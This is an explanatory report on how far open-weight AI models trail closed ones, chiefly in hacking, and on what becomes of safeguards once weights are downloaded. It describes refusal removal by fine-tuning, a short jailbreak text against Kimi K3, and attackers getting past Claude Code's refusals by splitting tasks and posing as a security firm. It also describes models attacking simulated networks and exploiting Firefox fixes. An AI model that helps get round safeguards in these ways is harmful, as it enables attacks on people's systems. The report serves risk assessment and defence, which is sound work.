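Governments pay particular attention to the lag in hacking skills because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag in two ways in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technical person with little security experience to those suited to experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task.

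They also ran the models in simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alert carried no penalty.

The following table combines these results with CAISI's. It lists the closed model that each open-weight model most resembled and the time between their releases.

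| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
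| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | 7 |

AISI concludes from these tests that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten in its internal tests of models from 2025. The seven-month figure comes from GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even at release, so DeepSeek's lag there was longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall in one because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

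AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but open-weight models are much cheaper per token. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more than 40 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would make up for some of its lag on tasks it solves only occasionally.

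Other measurements of hacking skill give similar results. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* relays Jack Clark's summary of a study that rated tasks by how long they take human professionals and found that Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. On a separate capabilities index for hacking that Epoch AI calculated in October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In September Epoch AI found a similar lag, about seven months, in a very different skill, understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

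Kimi K3's hacking results were much less impressive than its rankings. The two governments' centres tested it together in the week after its announcement. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

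The testers also used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned one into an attack that lets an intruder run code of their choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The centres did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months from these results. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the benchmark overall, below the 41 per cent CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5, which was nearly three months old when Kimi K3 came out. This suggests a lag of at least about three months. The comparison is approximate because the two scores come from separate tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in CAISI's own test but 24 per cent in the joint one.

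### The lag on a home computer

Nearly all of these results are for models too large for a typical PC. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500.

On 29 July 2025, Alibaba released an updated version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small MoE model that suits an ordinary desktop processor. It scored 71 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. The first closed model to score higher was o1, which OpenAI had released almost eight months earlier and which scored 75 per cent. The lag was the same on a broad test of knowledge and in a ranking by human voters. On Artificial Analysis's index, the Qwen model scored above o1 and trailed o3-mini by six months.

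Epoch AI had not published an update by the end of October 2026, but its May table allows a rough one. The table includes Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of an MoE model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. The model dates from February 2026 and scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that level by April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. Given the score's uncertainty range, the lag could be anywhere from about three months to over a year. The hosted version may also differ from the downloadable one.

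Nobody seems to have measured the lag for machines that run models on a CPU. Memory limits which models such a machine can run, but a model gives essentially the same answers on a CPU as on a graphics card, only more slowly. A desktop with 32 gigabytes of memory should therefore have about the same lag as the gaming card. With more memory the lag should be shorter, but the owner will probably run a compressed model whose quality no one has compared with that of closed models.

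Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

### Reasons to distrust the estimates

Developers can tune a model to a test without cheating. Test questions circulate online and end up in training data unless the developer filters them out. A developer can also write practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, which raises the model's score faster than its general ability. Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy to do with any public test. Closed developers can do the same, so tuning makes the lag look smaller only if open-weight developers do more of it. Epoch AI thinks they probably do, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than their public scores would suggest. Lambert mentions many complaints that Alibaba had tuned its Qwen 3.5 model to the tests.

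An informal 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, based mostly on data from Epoch AI, found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. If the private figures are right, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half. But the private figures may be somewhat too high, because evaluators normally have to send the questions to the servers of a closed model's developer, and those developers may gradually become familiar with even a private benchmark.

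Faults in running the model can also make the lag look longer. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and rent the open-weight model from another host. That host may use a compressed version or get the settings wrong, and the loss of quality can be too small to notice. Lambert says that some of the odd behaviour in Qwen 3.5 that people blamed on tuning may have come from errors on Alibaba's own service. CAISI avoids the problem by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controls. Even so, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI used outside hosts for the open-weight models it tested and made no special effort to get the best out of them, so it expects to have slightly underestimated their ability.

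The starting date of a lag is also uncertain. Evaluators usually count from a closed model's public release, but the company may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos model was finished in mid-February 2026, they calculate, 114 days passed before the public got Fable 5. On those dates, an open-weight model that caught up four months after the public release would have arrived nearly eight months after Mythos was finished. Open-weight developers also take time between training and release, which offsets part of this difference, though probably a smaller part if they do less safety testing.

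The right date depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model cares about what it can buy today. Someone comparing the laboratories' research needs the date training ended. A security team needs to know when it could first use the closed model on its own software, which may be a third date if the developer gives defenders early access.

Some of these errors understate the gap and others overstate it. Tuning and delayed releases, which understate it, probably matter more than hosting faults, which overstate it but can be ruled out by careful evaluators. A gap of six to eight months is therefore more believable for demanding work in 2026 than Epoch AI's average of four. Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap for coding and general questions, but the joint tests give little reason to think it did for hacking.

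### Why open-weight models keep catching up

Closed developers have more money, more computing power and more data from paying customers. Lambert writes that he and many other experts therefore expected their lead to grow. One explanation he considers is that ability rises only slowly with computing power. If every doubling adds about the same number of points, a company with eight times as much computing power leads by only about three times that number.

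Later developers also need less training compute to reach the same score. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a sixth of that, and V3 scores 7 points higher on the ECI. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores within 2 points of GPT-5 and took about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, and none of these estimates include experiments or failed attempts. Some of the reduction comes from MoE designs, and much of the rest presumably comes from better training methods and data.

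Part of the saving comes from knowing what works. The first company to develop a new kind of model pays for the ideas that fail, whereas its competitors can concentrate on the one that succeeded. Chinese laboratories also publish their methods and build on each other's. DeepSeek's reports, for example, describe its routing and load balancing in enough detail for others to copy. Lambert contrasts this open sharing with Silicon Valley, where technical secrets spread through conversations between friends.

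Distillation is a more direct way to learn from a competitor. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Each answer is a worked example that the developer would otherwise have to buy from a human expert or find by trial and error. The practice is contentious when a company distils a competitor's closed model through its public service, which usually violates the terms of use. Lambert thinks that constant distillation from the best closed models is probably a large part of why open-weight models are catching up.

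He also expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks each result, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The model learns from its own attempts, so the developer needs tasks and computing power more than it needs a teacher. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes all of its latest release's improvement over GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, to further training of the same base model. It is unclear from Z.ai's statement how much of that training was reinforcement learning and how much, if any, was distillation.

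The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well in general rankings but badly at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so a company that trained a model on their answers would get few good examples of exploits. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking, or Kimi K3 may lack the persistence that long attacks need. Uneven scores can't show how a developer trained its model. Records of the prompts sent to the closed service, and of the accounts that sent them, would be better evidence.

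### What could lengthen the lag

Closed models tend to pull ahead again when a new kind of ability appears. Cloutier and colleagues found this at the start of each era they describe, before other laboratories had worked out the leader's method. Hacking may be at such a point now. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances that AISI has recorded since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months may not hold for these advances, because the open-weight models it tested had caught up only with earlier closed models.

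Lambert thinks a lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely future and expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding. Public code is plentiful, and a computer can check whether a program works. Skills that lack such checks or depend on private data from business customers may take longer to copy.

The lag would also grow if the developers of the best open-weight models stopped releasing them. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026 and published weights for a version of it six months later. Such a delay adds to the lag even if the developer's research is as advanced as anyone's. A shortage of chips could also slow Chinese developers, although they have so far stayed close to their American competitors with much less training compute.

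Closed developers could make distillation harder by limiting who may use their best models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, so if the strongest closed models stay inside the companies that made them, its published estimate of the lag may shrink even as open models fall further behind.

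## What happens to safeguards once weights are downloaded

The lag measures what a model can do, not how it responds when someone asks for help with a crime. The developer's server-side safeguards do not apply to a downloaded model, and whoever downloads it can train away its refusals. How much this matters depends on what the model can do without these protections and on whether developers can build in protections that last.

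### Which controls end at download

UK AISI warns that a developer permanently loses the controls of a hosted service once it releases the weights. The table lists the main controls and two protections that are part of the model.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The company can ask who a user is and close the account | None |
| Monitoring | The company can look for abuse across many requests | None |
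| Rate limits | The company caps the number of requests | Only the hardware sets a limit |
| Filters | A separate program can block dangerous requests and answers | The owner decides whether to use one |
| Updates | All users get a fix at once | Owners can ignore it |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | Impossible |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Still there, but further training can remove them |
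| Missing knowledge | Part of the model | Still there, but an attacker can try to fill the gap |

Many people who use open-weight models never download them. Few could afford the hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3, so most will rent access from a hosting company. That company can check accounts and filter requests much as the developer would. But many companies host the same weights, so a customer turned away by one can try another.

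Hosts also have to build these protections themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that companies may need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products. A host usually gives a model standing instructions meant to override the user's, but gpt-oss-120b follows them less reliably than OpenAI's closed o4-mini. When testers tried to make each model reveal its instructions, gpt-oss-120b withheld them 83 per cent of the time and o4-mini 99 per cent.

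### Refusals and how they fail

The refusals trained into gpt-oss-120b hold up well against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. The model avoided unsafe answers in about 98 per cent of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a rate similar to o4-mini's.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used further training to bring the refusal rate of gpt-oss close to zero without lowering its general ability. They work at OpenAI and had its equipment, but outsiders have done much the same. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. Once someone with the right skills publishes such a version, others only have to download it.

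Some models' refusals can be bypassed even without further training. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this Moonshot model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It complied with up to 99.4 per cent when the researchers used the same short text each time to bypass its safeguards.

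Publishing a model's weights doesn't have to mean weak refusals. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* summarises 2025 tests in which CAISI used common jailbreaks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. In a related test of how easily outsiders could hijack an agent built on a model, gpt-oss did at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Good refusals are still useful in an open-weight model because they stop casual misuse and make a host's work easier, but they do little against someone willing to look for a modified copy.

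### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer must test a model without them to learn the risk of releasing it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it went further and tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b further with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, making one version that specialised in biology and another in hacking.

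They wanted to know whether either version would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. They mainly compared the two versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below that level. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests.

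The biology version learned to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, among other things. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it always refused. The retrained version beat the experts, who scored about 20 per cent, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three.

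Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model on 264 practice challenges that involved breaking into a program or decoding a message. On a separate set of professional challenges, it improved by less than the margin of error and stayed 3 percentage points below o3. None of the models could complete any of five attacks on simulated networks unaided. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from poor use of time and tools, and OpenAI had already trained the model to handle both better.

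Repeated attempts would help an attacker more, and nobody can cap their number on a private machine. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve three quarters of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. They point out that so many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

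OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other open-weight models could already do. The retrained biology version was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but usually by a small margin. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on one test and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on another. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained these competitors, so the real lead of gpt-oss is probably smaller. They conclude that its release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open-weight models can do.

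### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI had three outside parties review its method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test built from procedures not available online.

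OpenAI's model card explains why the company turned down the other three urgent recommendations. The reviewers wanted stronger supporting software in all the tests, but OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain. They also wanted OpenAI to drop one biology test from its criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. The third recommendation was to calculate what an attacker could achieve by using an open-weight model only for the questions that a closed one refuses. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, because most of its tests use harmless substitute questions that closed models rarely refuse.

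That last reply seems unsatisfactory, though it may be right about the tests, because someone planning an attack would ask real questions, which closed models do refuse. An open-weight model could therefore be useful to an attacker even if it is weaker than the closed one in every subject.

SecureBio also tested the retrained model. On four of its biology tests, the model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. Across a wider set of tasks, SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough than o3. These results are useful outside evidence, but OpenAI built the model that SecureBio tested and decided to release it. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision rested on OpenAI's internal framework without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable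 tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers have also tried to make safeguards last. Most methods change a finished model so that it can't easily use certain knowledge. But the knowledge tends to stay in the parameters, and attackers can usually recover it with at most a few hundred steps of further training. A step is one adjustment of the parameters after a small batch of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning such knowledge in the first place.

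The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the strictest version, a program removed every training document that contained at least two terms linked to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the total. For a second version, another small model recovered some of the harmless documents caught by this filter. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training and did not noticeably lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

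To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues started with a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also tested each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout, outperforming the best methods applied after training by more than ten times. Ordinary further training didn't bring the knowledge back either. Circuit breaking, one of the methods applied after training, quickly failed when the researchers trained the model only on Wikipedia articles.

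Filtering protected much less well when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but every combination failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. The weakness is more serious if the attacker has the document but needs help understanding or applying it.

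They also say that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, or roughly $100 if each costs $3 an hour to rent. OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford about 10,000 such attempts on a model of this size. Good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. But as with refusals, only one person has to do this work if they publish the result.

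Milder filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI also filtered dangerous material out of gpt-oss's training data, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut this way, and found that it scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology. The two studies are hard to compare directly, but a model can probably learn most of what a large collection contains from half of it.

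Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, and they found no consistent benefit from filtering out toxic language. Hacking is hard to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming. A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults will still have much of what it needs to exploit them.

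O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, dense and not trained to hold conversations, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a large MoE model. It is also unclear whether refusals in an MoE model depend on a few experts. If they do, refusals may be even easier to remove, and someone who deletes experts to save memory could weaken them by accident. The gpt-oss study measured refusals only for the model as a whole, so it doesn't show whether they depend on particular experts.

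### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open

The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. NIST, the American agency that includes CAISI, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The testers judged that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

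TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the institutes had switched off the American models' service-level safeguards for these tests, while the versions sold to the public have them on. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful than a stronger closed model to an attacker whose requests the closed one would block. Its poor results on the browser flaws still don't justify calling it a very good hacking model, as the head of a security company did in The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

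According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because outsiders can modify open-weight models and run them independently. Meta also says the model met release criteria based on its internal safety framework. The extra training should improve the refusals of the version people download. Showing what the model can do once those refusals are removed would require a test like OpenAI's, on a deliberately modified version, and Mint mentions no such test.

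Meta also kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, for its own services. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Commercial interest would explain the decision equally well. Withholding a model is the only measure here that doesn't depend on how a downloaded copy behaves.

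### How long a test result remains valid

OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss highly dangerous is good evidence about what a skilled team could do in 2025 with similar methods and a similar budget. It doesn't rule out that a government with more money, or someone with better data, could succeed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting software simple, and that putting the filtered documents back into the training data might have improved the model's capabilities more. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses information from earlier training, so an attacker who also trained it on new facts might make it more dangerous.

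The result also becomes less reassuring over time. If someone finds a better dataset or a cheaper way to retrain a model, they can apply it to every remaining copy of gpt-oss. Old copies become less dangerous in one respect, because an attacker would normally choose a newer, stronger model. But that model's developer may have tested it less thoroughly, and the new method may well work on it too.

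Newer open-weight models have already passed o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index, so the finding that retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 provides no assurance about Kimi K2.6. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology, as they do elsewhere, some may have reached a similar level by early 2026. However, none of the estimates of the lag is specific to biology, and OpenAI's classification may have been cautious. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* judged in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models did not yet seem able to do much damage, but expected that they could in future.

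Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in comparing each new model only with existing open-weight ones. Each release may add almost nothing to the risk, yet a series of them can take open-weight models past a level of risk that no developer would have accepted in one step. They recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

A developer can at least learn more by offering a model only as a service before releasing its weights, which can't be undone. During that time, outsiders can look for ways around the model's safeguards, and the developer can see how people try to misuse it and still correct mistakes. Moonshot allowed eleven days for this with Kimi K3, and Meta allowed six months with Muse Spark.

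## Recorded use and misuse of downloaded models

OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss and the joint tests of Kimi K3 were meant to show what someone could do with a downloaded model. Actual use is harder to observe because a private copy sends nothing back to its developer. The evidence comes from download counts, company statements, internet scans and security firms' reports, and most of it concerns ordinary work.

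### Ordinary use

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, which can't mean a billion users. Hugging Face, where most people get open-weight models, counts requests for a model's files. It therefore counts a company many times if its servers fetch the files again at every restart, and it misses anyone who copies them from a colleague's disk.

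Companies often choose these models for their price. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. A service that answers many customers at once needs data-centre graphics processors, so Airbnb's choice is evidence that open weights are popular, but not that companies run them on ordinary processors.

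OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many model providers, has published some of the few figures on rented use. It reported in December 2025 that open-weight models had reached about a third of the tokens it handled, and that about half of those tokens were for role-play and storytelling. Its customers choose among many models, so they are probably more willing than most to try an open-weight one. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for local machines, and the split between local and rented use is unknown.

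Without access to model files, the KTransformers engineers could not have moved a model's experts between processors, and Lasby and colleagues could not have deleted half of a model's experts. Security teams have also started to use open-weight models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security company Graphistry calls GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work of nearly frontier quality. A team that runs such a model privately can check unpublished code for flaws without sending it to anyone. The article also mentions hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they can get around the model's refusals, which shows interest but does not document an attack.

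### Home servers that strangers can reach

Some private use becomes visible by accident. Ollama, the desktop tool built on llama.cpp, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, by security researchers at SentinelLABS, describes a 293-day search for such machines, conducted with Censys, a firm that scans the internet. The search found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. A little over 30 per cent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

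Far fewer machines were online at any one time. The scanners saw 36 per cent of them only once, while about 23,000 that kept reappearing made up three quarters of all sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately counted 10,600 machines. Home internet addresses change, so the larger total may count some machines more than once.

The largest cloud companies hosted 32 per cent of these machines, so many were not in anyone's home. Another 32 per cent were on telecom and residential networks. A separate classification by network type put 56 per cent on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. SentinelLABS could not categorise between a sixth and a fifth of the machines, so the share of home computers is uncertain.

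Most owners were running small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the versions on offer used 4-bit formats. The three most popular families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, whose models are nearly all dense. The scans show little sign of people keeping huge MoE models in system memory. But they took place mostly in 2025, and they describe casual users much better than well-equipped ones, because someone who has spent $20,000 on a computer is probably more careful about who can reach it.

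It also found that at least 201 machines, about one in 900, used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The real number of owners who had switched off safeguards must be higher, because the researchers could read the instructions only on machines that exposed them, and a model retrained not to refuse doesn't need such instructions. Some of these owners may only have wanted to write violent fiction.

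SentinelLABS worries more about strangers using the machines. An intruder could generate spam on someone else's computer while the owner paid for the electricity. Almost half of the machines also advertised that their model could use tools, such as running programs or reading files, so a stranger might get private data by asking the model for it. A cloud company can disconnect a customer's exposed machine, but no such company controls a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS presents these dangers as possibilities and documents no crime committed through the machines.

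### Attacks and prototypes

The clearest case of an open-weight model being used in a real attack dates from June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PromptSteal, a program that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine. PromptSteal queried a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

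PromptSteal sent its requests to Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen credentials, rather than to a model the hackers ran themselves, so the company could cut off its access. The model also seems to have contributed little, since the commands it generated were simple and malware authors normally write such commands into the program in advance.

PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, used a local model. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, to write its scripts as it ran. ESET said that it had not seen PromptLock in any attack, and two days later it learned that the program was a research project. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* recounts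 that the doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University had built it to find out whether a model could carry out a whole attack. A real criminal would have had to keep the model elsewhere, because most victims would notice a 14-gigabyte file and a processor at full load.

A much more serious attack used a closed model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers got past its refusals by breaking the job into innocent-looking steps and posing as a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Closed access did not prevent the attack, but it allowed Anthropic to interrupt it and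 learn how it was done.

Criminals also seem to prefer closed models when they can get them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Xanthorox, a service whose sellers claimed to offer an independent model but relied on commercial ones with their safeguards bypassed. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes hackers who register accounts automatically and abuse free trials to get anonymous access to the most capable paid models. But Google sees misuse of its own Gemini service much more clearly than misuse of models on private computers, so its reports can't establish how common each kind is.

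### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

By autumn 2026 an open-weight model could do more than write simple commands. Browser makers have long had a problem called the patch gap. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them to Firefox users. It describes the fixes as routine improvements, but a skilled reader can work out which flaw a change repairs. Users' computers remain vulnerable to that flaw until the update arrives.

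Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. It was first told to look for fixes that had not shipped, and then worked alone. It had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

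GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. The model worked around crashes and dead ends, and combined several flaws when one was not enough. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, on which Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic test environment. An attacker would also need to pay for some of that, but only once. The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on one further unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the next attempt should be harder.

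Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, so their test provides little evidence about home computers. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no provider stopped them, which is some evidence about how well hosts work as a safeguard.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the most direct evidence is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues from February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have internet access either with or without the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

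In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) in the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant on any task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of the time evidently did not turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

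The trial's result now applies more to open-weight models than to closed ones. Open-weight models have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 on general benchmarks, so a downloaded model may be about as useful in a laboratory as the ones the participants had. No one seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

### What slow hardware prevents

A novice who wants advice doesn't need a fast computer. Good home machines can run some large MoE models at 20 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds. Reading the answer will take far longer, and the laboratory work will take longer still.

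A model working unattended at 20 tokens a second takes 5.8 days to generate ten million tokens. The next table compares one home machine with a rented service that runs 100 streams of text at once, each at the same speed.

| Job | Tokens generated | One home machine | 100 rented streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 500 | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
| A long software task | 10 million | 5.8 days | 83 minutes, if the work can be divided |
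| A million messages of 300 tokens | 300 million | 174 days | 1.7 days |

A patient person can therefore do a single large job at home, but anyone who wants to reach millions of people will do much better with rented graphics processors. Renting can also cost less than the electricity to run a home machine. Simple messages are a partial exception, because a small model may write them well enough and can run several times faster.

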